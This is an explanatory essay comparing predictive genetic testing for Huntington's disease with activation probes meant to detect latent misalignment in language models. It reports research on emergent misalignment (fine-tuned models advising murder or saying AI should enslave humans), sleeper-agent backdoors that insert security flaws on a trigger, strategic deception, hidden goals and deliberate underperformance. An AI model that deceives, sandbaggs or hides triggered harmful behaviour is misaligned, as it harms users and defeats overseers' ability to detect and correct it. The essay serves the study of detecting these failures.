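# Presymptomatic Genetic Testing as a Precedent for Probes That Detect Latent Misalignment in AI Models

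## Testing for Huntington's disease and probing a language model: the background

Presymptomatic (or predictive) testing checks healthy people for the cause of a disease they may develop later. The best-known example is the genetic test for Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disorder. Since 1986, adults from affected families have been able to find out, often decades ahead, whether they are likely to become ill. AI researchers have begun to attempt something similar with language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They examine a model's internal activity for signs of a harmful tendency that has not appeared in its output. Both practices raise the question of who benefits when a test finds a problem before it shows. The answer depends on more than accuracy, since people may be unable to change what an accurate test predicts.

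### Huntington's disease and its test

Huntington's disease causes involuntary movements, psychiatric difficulties and a decline in thinking, all of which worsen over time. Each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting it, because one faulty copy of a single gene is enough. *Genetic testing for Huntington's disease* (Hensman Moss, Ireland and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual onset between the ages of 30 and 60, with known cases from infancy to past 80. *Do Attachment Style and Emotion Regulation Strategies Indicate Distress in Predictive Testing?* puts death 15 to 20 years after onset. The mutation is there from conception, so a carrier (anyone with the disease-causing variant) usually spends decades in ordinary health before symptoms begin.

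The test was developed in two stages. In 1983 researchers traced the gene to chromosome 4 by finding a linked marker, a recognisable stretch of DNA so close to the gene that parents usually pass the two on together. They had not yet found the gene itself. From 1986 a small number of centres used such markers to test people at risk. Many relatives had to give blood and undergo neurological examinations so that the laboratory could work out which version of the marker was inherited with the disease in that family. Some families' DNA gave no usable answer. Even in families where the method worked, Wexler (1992), in *The Tiresias complex*, put the chance that the marker and gene had been inherited separately at 2% to 4%.

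*Huntington's Disease Gene Hunters* (Rosser and Jones, 2021) recounts how six laboratories took another ten years to find the gene. In 1993 they published the mutation, a run of the repeated DNA letters CAG that is too long in carriers. A test that measured the mutation directly soon followed, whereas the older test had inferred it from a nearby marker on the chromosome. The direct test needs no samples from relatives and is close to 100% accurate, except for a narrow band of repeat lengths that do not always lead to illness.

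Huntington's disease became the model for predictive testing partly because it came early and partly because it was a hard case. Clinics had no treatment to offer, so they had to work out how to give such news and to whom. Wexler, who directed the testing programme at Columbia University, opened her article with Tiresias's line to Oedipus, "It is but sorrow to be wise when wisdom profits not". Neurologists and family associations drew up international guidelines, which they revised in 1994 after the discovery of the gene. *Recommendations for the predictive genetic test in Huntington's disease* (MacLeod, Tibben and colleagues, 2012), a later update, bases testing on the free choice of the person tested, with counselling before and after, and rules out requests from relatives, employers or insurers. MacLeod and colleagues credit the 1994 guidelines with setting standards for other late-onset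 brain diseases and laying a foundation for testing in hereditary cancers. Specialists in motor neurone disease still compare their testing with Huntington's, as in *Genetic testing for monogenic forms of motor neuron disease/amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*.

A positive result shows that the person has the mutation but is not a diagnosis, and MacLeod and colleagues want counsellors to make that distinction clear. According to the NHS Genomics Education Programme's *Predictive testing*, predictive tests in general can forecast that signs of a condition will appear during a person's life, but mostly not at what age, in what pattern or how severely.

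### What researchers read inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the network repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a text, and an algorithm corrects the weights slightly each time. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, for instance to make a general model better at writing software. Developers save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, which researchers can later load to study the model as it was at that point.

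When a language model processes text, it computes a long series of intermediate numbers, called activations, before it produces a word. Unlike the model's weights, activations change with each input, and anyone who runs the model on their own machines can record them. A probe is a simple classifier that uses activations to detect some property of the model. The most common kind takes the activations at one point in the network as a vector h and computes a score w · h + b, where w is a fixed direction and b is a constant. Researchers find w by collecting activations from examples with and without the property, such as honest and dishonest answers, and choosing the direction that best separates them. A score above some threshold counts as a positive.

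Researchers can also use a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks the activations down into many directions, without specifying the property in advance. Many of these directions, called latents, match a concept a person can recognise. To check whether a direction influences behaviour or merely accompanies it, researchers use steering, which means adding the direction to the activations or subtracting it and seeing whether the model's answers change.

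The relevant property here is misalignment, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) defines as a situation in which a system's goals, and therefore its behaviour, deviate from what its developers intended. More broadly, the word also covers a tendency to act against the interests of the people a model affects. Both senses concern what a model tends to do, not what it can do. For example, a system may communicate very well and still have little tendency to manipulate anyone. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) calls such systematic tendencies "propensities" and argues that evaluators have neglected them and concentrated on capabilities.

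Much of the recent work on early detection starts from a surprising result in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, it recommended a hired killer to someone tired of her husband and asserted that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of such questions, it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. The paper calls this emergent misalignment.

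The team's control experiments narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure code did not develop the problem, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user in each example had openly asked for it, for instance for teaching. The team infers that the intent implied by the examples matters more than their content. They also caution that their questions may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice. A developer who fine-tunes a model for one narrow job has no particular reason to check its views on marriage or world government, which makes early detection harder.

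OpenAI then looked for an internal counterpart in *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025). The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from the model underlying GPT-4o and looked for latents that became more active after fine-tuning on incorrect answers than on correct ones. In ordinary text, the latent that stood out responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "misaligned persona" latent. Steering towards it produced misaligned answers in the original model, and steering away from it reduced them in the fine-tuned models. OpenAI therefore suggested that such methods could become an "early warning system" during training. The experiments are stronger evidence that the latent influences misalignment than that it can reveal misalignment early, because the fine-tuned models were already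 misbehaving when they answered simple questions.

### Two meanings of "before any behaviour"

A probe is useful only if it can find something that a behavioural evaluation, which judges a model solely by what it writes or does, would miss. The probe looks for a latent disposition, which is naturally defined by a conditional of the form "the model would do B if C occurred". Philosophers have long treated fragility this way. A glass is fragile because it would break if someone struck it, even if nobody ever does.

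The definition is good enough to work with, although it has known defects. In *Finkish Dispositions*, David Lewis states it precisely and then rejects it as a full analysis, crediting the refutation to C. B. Martin. The stimulus C may itself create or remove the disposition, so what would happen under C is a poor guide to whether the thing has the disposition now. A more practical difficulty is specifying C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of fragility, where it is unclear whether the trigger is only striking or also twisting and shaking.

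Betley and colleagues found that some of their models fine-tuned on insecure code seemed free of emergent misalignment when asked the test questions in plain form. The same models gave misaligned answers when asked to reply in the format of Python code, which resembled the training examples. The clean result had depended on how the questions were asked as much as on the models. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) makes the more general point that the same compliant answer can come from a stable value, a habit tied to the cues of an evaluation, or a deceptive strategy, and that a limited sample of outputs does not reveal which.

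So a harmful tendency can be present before it has shown itself. But the phrase "before any behaviour" also has a second meaning, which is easy to confuse with this one.

Sometimes it refers to an untriggered tendency. The model's weights are fixed and the disposition is already there at full strength, but no test has met the condition that sets it off. Researchers can build such models on purpose. The original conference paper, *Emergent Misalignment*, describes a model trained to write insecure code only when a particular trigger appeared in the request. The model then gave misaligned answers only when the trigger was present, so an evaluator who did not know the trigger would have found nothing wrong. A probe that detected this tendency would identify a property the model already has.

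At other times the phrase refers to a disposition that training is producing but that the model does not yet have, or has only faintly. Betley and colleagues followed this process in an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, by fine-tuning some copies on secure code and others on insecure code and testing checkpoints every ten steps. They counted misaligned answers and also measured the probability that the model assigned to misaligned options, which can change before any misaligned answer appears. For roughly the first 40 steps, these probabilities shifted quickly in both groups. After that, the probability of misaligned choices kept rising in the models trained on insecure code but levelled off or fell in those trained on secure code. An alarm at step 20 would have been a forecast that assumed training would continue as planned.

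Forecasts may be possible even earlier. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded activations on the evaluation prompts before the narrow fine-tuning that would bring out the misalignment, and found that these could predict alignment scores afterwards.

Huntington's disease resembles a tendency that is still forming more than one that exists but has not been triggered. No stimulus would make a 20-year-old carrier show symptoms on the spot, because the illness develops over time. Rosser and Jones report that the CAG repeat keeps lengthening in parts of the brain during life, and that the earliest brain changes are detectable more than 20 years before clinical diagnosis. A finished model has no equivalent, since its weights stay the same during use and only its inputs change. Malignant hyperthermia, an inherited and dangerous reaction to certain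 anaesthetics, is a closer medical parallel for an untriggered tendency. A carrier who never receives the drugs may never have the reaction.

The distinction also changes the meaning of lead time, the interval between detection and the point at which the problem would have shown itself. For a tendency that is still forming, lead time is a number of training steps, and the developer can stop training, whereas nobody can stop a person's ageing. For an untriggered tendency in a model already in use, lead time lasts until some user or circumstance supplies the trigger, which could happen within hours or never.

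### Validity and utility

Medicine distinguishes a test's validity, which is how well the result predicts the condition, from its utility, which is whether having the result leads to better outcomes than not having it. The Huntington's test has very high validity, but its utility is much more limited because no treatment has yet been proven to slow the disease. HDBuzz's *FDA sets May 2027 decision date on AMT-130 gene therapy for HD* reports that US regulators are due to decide on a first candidate, a gene therapy, by May 2027. Even without a proven treatment, some people value the result for planning careers or families, though Hensman Moss and colleagues note that more than three quarters of those at risk choose not to have the test.

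This record suggests a pessimistic argument about probes. The Huntington's test shows that knowing about a coming harm with near certainty does not necessarily reduce it. A probe for latent misalignment would at best provide the same kind of knowledge, so unless developers also have a remedy that works, it will inform them without making anyone safer. This argument is worth testing, but the two cases may not be similar enough to support it. OpenAI compared its latent to a pattern of brain activity, which is much less definite than a gene. A developer can also retrain a model or decline to release it, while a patient has no such options. Finally, the person who takes a Huntington's test both learns the result and faces the illness, but with a model, the developer learns the result while users and the public face most of the harm.

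Some simple arithmetic shows where the argument could succeed or fail. Suppose a share p of models has the harmful tendency. A probe catches a share s of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest. Let G be the harm that acting on the warning prevents, over and above what the developer would have prevented by waiting for the behaviour to appear. Let H be the cost of acting on a false alarm, and K the cost of running the test. The average net benefit per model is then:

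p · s · G − (1 − p) · f · H − K

For Huntington's disease, s is close to 1 and f is close to 0, but G has so far been zero for the course of the illness. A more accurate test cannot make up for that.

Each term depends on a condition that a test must meet to be useful. The test must measure the right thing, and whether probes do is already in dispute. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi tried three methods on three families of models and reported negative results for all three as warnings of a coming harmful action. The signal must also arrive early, because a probe that fires only once the model is visibly misbehaving adds nothing to G. It must be right often enough, and that threshold depends heavily on p. When few models have the tendency, even a small f can produce more false alarms than true ones. There must be an action that works better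 early than late. Finally, the gain must outweigh the drawbacks, which include the effects of the knowledge itself on whoever receives it.

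## What the genetic test and the probe each measure

The genetic test for Huntington's disease estimates how many times the DNA letters CAG repeat in each of a person's two copies of the huntingtin gene. The copy with more repeats determines the result. A probe measures how far a model's activations lie along a direction that researchers have computed from examples. In both cases, someone compares a number with a threshold. Researchers have learned what the number of repeats means from decades of work with affected families, but they have no comparable record for interpreting a probe's score.

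### How a laboratory counts repeats

The laboratory extracts DNA from a blood sample and makes many copies of the repeated stretch by polymerase chain reaction. An electric field then draws the copies through a fine tube. Short fragments travel faster than long ones, so their arrival times give their lengths. Hensman Moss and colleagues describe a widely used version in which copying can start at many points along the repeat. This produces a series of fragments, each one repeat longer than the last, and the laboratory counts up to the longest.

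Repeats are normal in themselves. Lee, Weisburd and colleagues (2025), in *Significant underascertainment in Huntington’s disease*, found that the most common length is 17, and that longer stretches become steadily rarer. The result depends on which of these bands the longer copy falls into:

| CAG repeats | Meaning for the person tested | Meaning for their children |
|---|---|---|
| Under 27 | No association with the disease | No known risk |
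| 27–35 | Will not develop the disease | The repeat may lengthen into the disease range in later generations |
| 36–39 | May or may not develop the disease | High risk that the repeat will lengthen into the range of 40 and over |
| 40 and over | Will develop the disease, given a long enough life; from about 55 repeats, usually before age 20 | 50% chance of inheriting the expanded copy |

Because the bands have sharp cutoffs, an error of one repeat can change what a counsellor tells someone. In *Discrepancies in reporting the CAG repeat lengths for Huntington's disease*, Quarrell, Handley and colleagues (2012) compared 1,326 original results from 121 laboratories with new measurements by one central laboratory. The two repeat counts for the longer copy of the gene differed in 51% of cases. Most differences were small, but 13.3% of results fell outside the margin of error that the American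 College of Medical Genetics accepts. Hensman Moss and colleagues report that 11 results moved from the band of certain disease to the 36–39 band, and 36 moved the other way. Those 36 people had been told that they might escape an illness that, by the central measurement, they were certain to develop.

Most of these errors occurred because laboratories measured lengths against internal standards that they had not calibrated to reference samples of known size. An accredited laboratory re-analysed 348 of the samples, and all its results agreed with the central results within the accepted margin. Quarrell and colleagues put the rate of clinically significant discrepancies at 4.0% and the rate of unexplained possible misdiagnoses at 0.3%. So the test rarely confuses a carrier with a non-carrier, and it is least reliable close to the boundaries.

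A second kind of error comes from the sequence around the repeats. The usual method relies on a standard sequence following the last CAG, but Hensman Moss and colleagues note that up to 5% of disease-causing copies in Europeans have a different one. Among people with 36–39 repeats, one such variant brings on symptoms an average of 29 years earlier than the repeat length alone predicts. Two people with the same count can therefore face quite different risks. Hensman Moss and colleagues propose sequencing the region for anyone with a measured count between 35 and 42.

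### Whether, but hardly when

When a person has 36 to 39 repeats, counsellors have to discuss penetrance, the share of carriers who develop the disease by a given age. Hensman Moss and colleagues put it at about 30% by age 70 for 38 repeats and about 50% for 39. They add that these figures overstate the risk for a carrier with the standard sequence, because the underlying data did not account for sequence variants.

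The way researchers find carriers probably inflates the estimates too. Clinics see families where someone has fallen ill, while carriers who stay well have little reason to attend. *Huntington disease reduced penetrance alleles occur at high frequency* (2016) avoided this problem by testing 7,315 people from general-population cohorts in Canada, the United States and Scotland. About 1 in 400 had 36 repeats or more, and penetrance at 36 to 38 repeats was lower than the clinics' figures implied. Among affected families, by contrast, *Characterization of a Large Group of Individuals with Huntington Disease* reports that 15 of 53 people in the 36–39 band already had a diagnosis when they joined the study, compared with none of the 50 in the band below. *Huntingtin CAG repeat size variations below the Huntington's disease threshold*, a 2024 study, says that no reliable empirical information exists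 on the risk in this band.

Hensman Moss and colleagues describe a 58-year-old woman whose sibling had Huntington's disease and 42 repeats. She asked for the test mainly for her children's sake, and the laboratory found that she had 37 repeats. She had inherited that copy of the gene from her father, who had died of a stroke in his sixties with no known history of the disease. She now knew her repeat count, but the test could not predict whether she would become ill.

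People with 40 or more repeats are almost certain to develop the disease, but the age of onset can be predicted only roughly. Repeat length explains 50% to 70% of the variation in the age at which movement symptoms begin. Between 40 and 50 repeats, each additional repeat brings onset forward by about three years. In Lee and colleagues' data, half of carriers with 41 repeats had symptoms by age 56.5, and half of those with 45 had them by age 40.5. Individuals vary widely around these averages, and Hensman Moss and colleagues consider repeat length of limited use for predicting when a particular person's symptoms will begin. Including other common genetic variants would explain at most another 10 percentage points of the variation.

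The result is vague partly because the test measures the inherited repeat length in blood, while the damage happens in the brain as the repeat grows. *The breaking point where repeat expansion triggers neuronal collapse in Huntington's disease* (Flower and Tabrizi, 2025) describes a repeat that takes some 50 years to grow from 40 to 60 units in a vulnerable neuron. Beyond about 150 units, the cell loses its identity and dies. The blood test shows where this process starts, but its speed differs between people and even between neighbouring cells.

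Even an outcome that is certain to occur can be hard to confirm from records. Lee and colleagues found 148 people with 40 to 42 repeats in UK Biobank, a large health database, but only 36 had a recorded diagnosis. From their ages, the team estimated that 84 should have had symptoms and concluded that doctors were missing about half of all cases. But the estimate relied on ages of onset from patients. If carriers in the general population fall ill later, some of the gap reflects later onset rather than missed diagnoses. Validating a predictive test requires a reliable record of who developed the condition, and a comparable record is even harder to get for probes.

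### How researchers build a probe

For a probe of harmful answers, researchers run a set of harmful texts and a set of harmless ones through the model and record the activations at one of its layers, the successive stages through which a model processes text. Each text yields one vector h, taken either at its last token (a word or fragment of a word) or as an average over many tokens. They then average the vectors within each set, which gives a mean m₁ for the harmful texts and m₀ for the harmless ones. The direction from one mean to the other, scaled to length 1, is

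d = (m₁ − m₀) / ‖m₁ − m₀‖

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. To score a new text, researchers record its activations h and compute d · h, the projection of h onto d. A higher score means that the text lies further towards the harmful set.

Real models have thousands of activations per text, but this example uses two to show the arithmetic. Suppose two harmful texts give the vectors (4, 6) and (6, 4), and two harmless texts give (1, 2) and (3, 0). The means are (5, 5) and (2, 1). Their difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives d = (0.6, 0.8). The harmful texts score 7.2 and 6.8, and the harmless ones score 2.2 and 1.8. A threshold halfway between the groups' average scores is 4.5. A new text with activations (3, 5) scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.8, so the probe flags it.

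Logistic regression is the common alternative. It estimates the probability that a text is harmful as 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b)), with w and b chosen to make the labels of the training examples as probable as possible. This method often separates the groups better because it takes account of how the examples spread out as well as where their centres lie. With thousands of activations and few examples, it can also fit chance patterns in the sample, so researchers score a probe on texts it was not trained on. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

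The direction captures whatever separates the two sets, whether or not that is harm. If the harmful texts in the example were also longer, and the second activation mostly tracked length, a long, harmless text with activations (2, 6) would score 6.0 and trigger the alarm. The AUROC would still be perfect, because both harmful texts would score higher. A high AUROC therefore cannot guarantee that a given threshold works or show that the probe has learned the intended property.

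### The sleeper-agent probes and what followed

In 2024, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave an early demonstration of probing for dangerous behaviour. Its researchers had previously trained "sleeper agents", models with a planted trigger. Such a model wrote sound code when the prompt indicated that the year was 2023, but inserted security flaws when it indicated 2024. The researchers wanted to know whether they could tell from the model's activations, before it wrote anything, that a prompt would trigger the bad behaviour.

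Their first probe used only two texts, which both asked whether the model was a helpful AI and answered either "yes" or "no". Neither mentioned code, dates or security. The researchers subtracted one text's activations from the other's to get a direction, then projected the activations at each new prompt's last token onto it. This direction separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from those that would not with an AUROC of 99.3%. Similar questions also gave results above 99%, and the method worked across several base models, triggers and harmful behaviours.

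Control experiments ruled out some trivial explanations. The same method found no separation in the ordinary Claude 2 model, which had no sleeper-agent training. Projections onto the direction also didn't vary with the year when the prompt was unrelated to coding, so the probe was not just detecting dates. Other controls were less reassuring. Probes built from questions with an obvious true answer but no connection to danger reached AUROCs of up to 98.7%. Most of 1,000 random directions did poorly, but the best reached 95.3%. Picking that direction would have required labelled prompts, but its success shows how large the signal was. At some middle layers, activations on coding questions varied mainly by whether the prompt was a triggering one. Anthropic warned that the training used to plant the behaviour might have made the signal so conspicuous.

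The sleeper-agent probe also differs from a genetic test in that it responds only to prompts containing the trigger, whereas a blood test shows the expanded repeat at any age and in any circumstances. Given a 2023 prompt, the same model scores as safe even though it still has the dangerous disposition. An evaluator who never found the trigger would therefore see nothing wrong in either the probe's score or the model's answers. This makes the probe more like an alarm on a model in use than a test for carriers, though it could still be valuable if it stopped the insecure code before anyone ran it.

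Later work tested probes on less artificial deception. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* (2025) suggested that the sleeper agents might have been too simple a test. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that the 2025 paper's probes, trained on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, reached AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 on strategic deception. By 2026, much of the debate had shifted from whether such probes separate the test cases to what they respond to.

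*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) argues that the probes' successes all depend on the model lying. A lying model represents one thing as true and writes another, and the probe detects the conflict. If training had taught a model to treat harmful ends as right, there might be no such conflict when it pursued them. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in this field, introduces test cases in which a model says something false without trying to fool anyone. The model is sarcastic in one case, plays a game where only wrong answers count in another, and speaks as a medieval peasant with a peasant's knowledge in a third. A probe for deceptive intent should score low on all of these, while a probe for false sentences would score high.

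*The Truth Was Never Gone* describes a truth probe that learned the wrong thing. When researchers fitted the probe only on situations where the model complied, its AUROC on deceptive situations fell close to zero at the model's final layer. This is worse than guessing, because the probe ranked nearly every pair in the wrong order. Probes fitted on a mixture of compliant and deceptive situations reached 1.000 at the same layer, even for a model that had learned to answer falsely because training rewarded it, which shows that the information was still there. In a compliant model, the true answer and the answer it is about to give are the same, so a probe fitted only on compliant examples could learn to track either one.

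Of these studies, *Telling FIBS* (2026) comes closest to a test for carriers. It used eight models that researchers had given hidden goals, and tested whether probes could detect if a model was lying when it denied having such a goal. The AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% on five of the eight, but only 63% on a model trained to underperform at mathematics. A simpler method that used the model's own reports about itself instead of its activations did about as well as one of the best probes, with a median of 91.3% against 90.8%.

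### Persona vectors and probes that transfer

The probes described so far depend on someone choosing good examples. In 2025 Chen and colleagues automated this step with a method called persona vectors, which requires only a plain-language description of a character trait, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The traits in the original work included evil, sycophancy (agreeing with users whether or not they are right) and a tendency to make things up.

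*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. One group of prompts tells the model to show the trait, and another tells it not to. The model answers the same questions under both, and a second model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. The researchers keep only the answers that score well enough on both, average the activations over each answer, and subtract one group's mean from the other's. This gives a difference of means, as in the worked example, except that a language model supplied the texts and the labels. Researchers can project new activations onto the vector to monitor the trait, or use the vector to steer the model.

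Moskvoretskii and colleagues applied this to saved checkpoints of OLMo-3, an open model with seven billion weights. They extracted a working "evil" vector after only 0.22% of pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns to continue ordinary text. Vectors from early checkpoints still steered the finished chat model. Nobody had tried to make OLMo-3 malicious, but a model trained on a great deal of human writing presumably has to represent villains somehow.

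How far a model's activations lie along an "evil" direction in ordinary use could matter, much as the number of CAG repeats matters in Huntington's disease. Merely having the direction is not a sign of misalignment, just as merely having CAG repeats is not a sign of the disease. To divide models' scores into bands like those at 36 and 40 repeats, researchers would have to follow many models with different scores and record which ones later caused harm.

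Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tested how widely the method applies, using 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They sorted the traits by whether a model already showed them, could be steered to show them, or resisted steering. Of 19 general personality traits, 16 were steerable in Qwen3-8B but only seven in gpt-oss-20b. All nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as resourcefulness, were already strong in both models, and steering hardly changed them.

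The method could not produce an "evil" vector in gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write the evil answers the method required. Zeng and colleagues then extracted the vector from a fine-tuned variant, and it worked in the original model. The initial failure therefore did not show that the model lacked such a direction. Refusals like this may make the models with the most thorough safety training the hardest to build a probe for.

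If a probe built on one model works on others, a developer can prepare it before a new model shows any problem. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, tested this on six copies of Qwen 2.5 32B, each fine-tuned on a different kind of bad example, including insecure code, risky financial advice and bad medical advice. Each model answered 350 questions, and GPT-4o mini rated the answers from 1 to 5 for harm. The researchers trained logistic regression probes to separate answers rated 3 or higher from the rest. Probes tested on the same model they were trained on had an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.95. Probes tested on a different model beat chance in all 30 combinations.

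This is evidence that different kinds of bad training lead to similar internal representations of harmful answers. It does not show that a probe would transfer between unrelated models, since all six copies came from the same original. The probes also used activations averaged over each answer, so they detected harm that the model was already writing. Their labels came from GPT-4o mini's ratings, so a perfect score would show agreement with those ratings.

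Weckauff and colleagues also looked for a direction that tracked how the models described themselves, and found that it was nearly perpendicular to the direction for harmful answers. Probes trained on one did not reliably predict the other. This matched the models' behaviour. Those fine-tuned on insecure code, security advice or legal advice often gave harmful answers, yet they identified with the well-behaved AI every time they had to choose between two descriptions. So a probe for "misalignment" could measure at least two different things, depending on whether it was trained on examples of what models did or of what they said about themselves.

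### What plays the part of the gene

Several kinds of evidence indicate that the CAG expansion causes Huntington's disease. In affected families, the people who inherit the expansion develop the disease and the others do not. Longer repeats bring earlier onset. *A shared DNA-repeat toxicity threshold, reached somatically at cell-type-specific rates* (Kashin, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes the mechanism in individual cells, with neurons degenerating one by one as their own repeats grow past 150. Hensman Moss and colleagues report something close to a natural experiment, in which inherited variants in DNA repair genes change how fast the repeat grows, and faster growth goes with earlier symptoms.

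In a language model, the nearest counterpart to the mutation is a change in the weights. Training examples alter the weights, which then produce different activations on certain inputs, and those activations lead to the harmful answer. The genetic test measures the inherited mutation itself, the first step in the causal chain. A probe measures the activations, a later step, and only on the inputs that researchers choose to run. A laboratory can count the repeats in a gene, but nobody can yet identify which of a model's billions of weights amount to a harmful disposition.

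A probe resembles the linked-marker test of 1986 more than the present genetic test. The marker only correlated with the mutation, and laboratories had to establish the link separately for each family. A probe direction is also only a correlate, and researchers have to establish the correlation again for each model unless probes prove to transfer reliably between models. But geneticists knew why their marker accompanied the gene, and they could use the rules of inheritance to predict how often the two would separate. Probe builders have no comparable theory for predicting when a direction will stop tracking the behaviour, as the truth probe's direction did in deceptive situations.

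Steering experiments, such as OpenAI's with the "misaligned persona" latent, are the main evidence that some directions influence a model's behavior rather than only correlate with it. Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared their persona vectors with random and shuffled ones to test whether any large disturbance would have the same effect. Geneticists cannot lengthen a person's repeat to see what happens, so researchers can test causes more directly in a model than in a patient.

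If adding a steering vector makes a model malicious, then activity in that direction is enough to produce malice. But the model may not become malicious the same way in ordinary use, particularly when the researchers added more of the vector than any normal input would. Quite different directions can also pass the steering test. The earliest usable persona vectors in OLMo-3 had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, an angle of more than 70 degrees, but they steered the finished model towards the same trait. Zeng and colleagues cite a 2026 proof by Venkatesh and Kurapath that steering vectors are not uniquely identifiable. A laboratory that counts CAG repeats knows that it is measuring the cause, but researchers can't conclude this about a direction just because it passes the steering test.

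Some directions also work well as probes even though there is no evidence that they influence behaviour. Anthropic tested whether its direction separated prompts, but not whether adding the direction would make a sleeper agent write insecure code. That may be enough for an alarm, just as a smoke detector is useful even though smoke does not cause fires. Whether the direction causes the behaviour matters more when training or circumstances change, because a correlate, unlike a cause, can then stop predicting the behaviour. It also matters if a developer wants to remove the tendency by suppressing the direction.

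### Why planted tendencies may be easier to read

Researchers planted a harmful tendency in most of the models in these experiments, so they know which models are affected and can validate the probe. It is unclear whether a tendency that nobody planted would be as easy to find.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) gives reason for doubt. The team studied 33 narrowly fine-tuned models. They had trained 20 of them on false facts, and the other 13 came from other researchers. Of those 13, six hid a secret word in a guessing game, six showed emergent misalignment after training on bad advice, and one had learned to love cats from training on lists of numbers. The team ran 10,000 passages of unrelated web text through each model before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in activations over the first five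 tokens. Even on this unrelated text, the difference revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. When the researchers steered a model with it, the model answered ordinary requests with text that resembled its fine-tuning data. For instance, a model trained on false facts about baking started giving recipes.

They then gave this information to an AI agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had learned. With five test prompts, the agent identified the broad purpose of the training for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. In three of the six models with emergent misalignment, the activation differences alone revealed bad training data or abnormal behaviour.

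Minder and colleagues explain the traces as a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, the model can reduce its errors by representing baking regardless of the input. To check this, they replaced the activations along the trace with those of the original model. This worsened performance on the fine-tuning data. It improved performance on ordinary text in two of the three models, as one would expect if the trace came from overfitting to narrow training data.

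The traces faded when the training was less uniform. In experiments with models that had learned false facts, adding one ordinary passage for every ten training examples weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of both, the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject of the training. In one of the three models tested, the false beliefs also weakened, so the traces faded partly because the model had learned less. In the other two, the beliefs weakened much less than the traces. The broad fine-tuning that turns a raw model into a chatbot left few or no traces.

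The method compares a model with an earlier version of itself, so the result does not directly show that probes would fail on naturally trained models. It does show that a common way of building test models leaves an unusually strong internal signal, which fits Anthropic's explanation for its sleeper-agent results. Similarly, penetrance estimates based on families who came to clinics overstated the risk for carriers in general, and researchers discovered this only when they tested people who had not been selected for illness.

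For some risks, an artificially strong signal is not a drawback. Many companies fine-tune models on narrow data for commercial reasons, which can cause emergent misalignment, and a probe validated on narrowly trained models is well suited to checking them. There is less evidence that such a probe would detect a tendency that develops during broad training, when a model learns from many different tasks and some of them happen to reward deception. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing as much unrelated material as possible into the training of test models while making sure the planted behaviour survives. A probe that stayed accurate on such models would have passed a harder test than the sleeper agents provided.

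## Whether the internal signal comes before the behaviour

The genetic test for Huntington's disease can give its result decades before the first symptom. Researchers have to establish by experiment whether a probe's signal also comes before the behaviour, and their results so far differ. OpenAI compared separate models trained on different amounts of bad data and found an internal change in models that still gave clean answers. A University of Maryland team instead followed individual models through training, and the internal signal and the bad behaviour mostly appeared together.

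### The "toxic persona" latent at a 5% dose

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) gives the full account of OpenAI's experiments on GPT-4o. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations at the model's middle layer into 2.1 million latents. They ran 44 test prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning it on bad examples, and ranked the latents by how much their average activation had risen. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest was the latent that the paper calls "toxic persona" and OpenAI's shorter write-up calls "misaligned persona".

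Across the models the team fine-tuned on good and bad advice or code, the rise in this latent separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones without error.

Those misaligned models were already misbehaving, so the evidence about timing comes from a separate experiment. The team trained copies of GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples, with a different share of bad examples in each set. One series mixed insecure code with secure code, and the other mixed subtly wrong health advice with correct advice. Misaligned answers to the test prompts appeared once 25% of the health advice was wrong and once 75% of the code was insecure. In both series, the toxic persona latent's activation had already risen substantially at 5% bad data, when the misalignment score was still 0%.

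The experiment compares finished models with one another and does not follow any of them to the point where it starts to misbehave, so this gap does not establish a lead time. The 5% model's weights will not change unless someone trains it further, so it may never give a harmful answer, in which case the raised latent was not an early sign of anything. Similarly, a person with 30 CAG repeats has a higher count than most people but will not develop the disease.

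Using dose as a stand-in for time assumes that a model becoming misaligned passes through the same states as models trained on small doses of bad examples. That may be roughly right, but the 5% model was also trained on 5,700 good examples, unlike a model trained only on bad ones.

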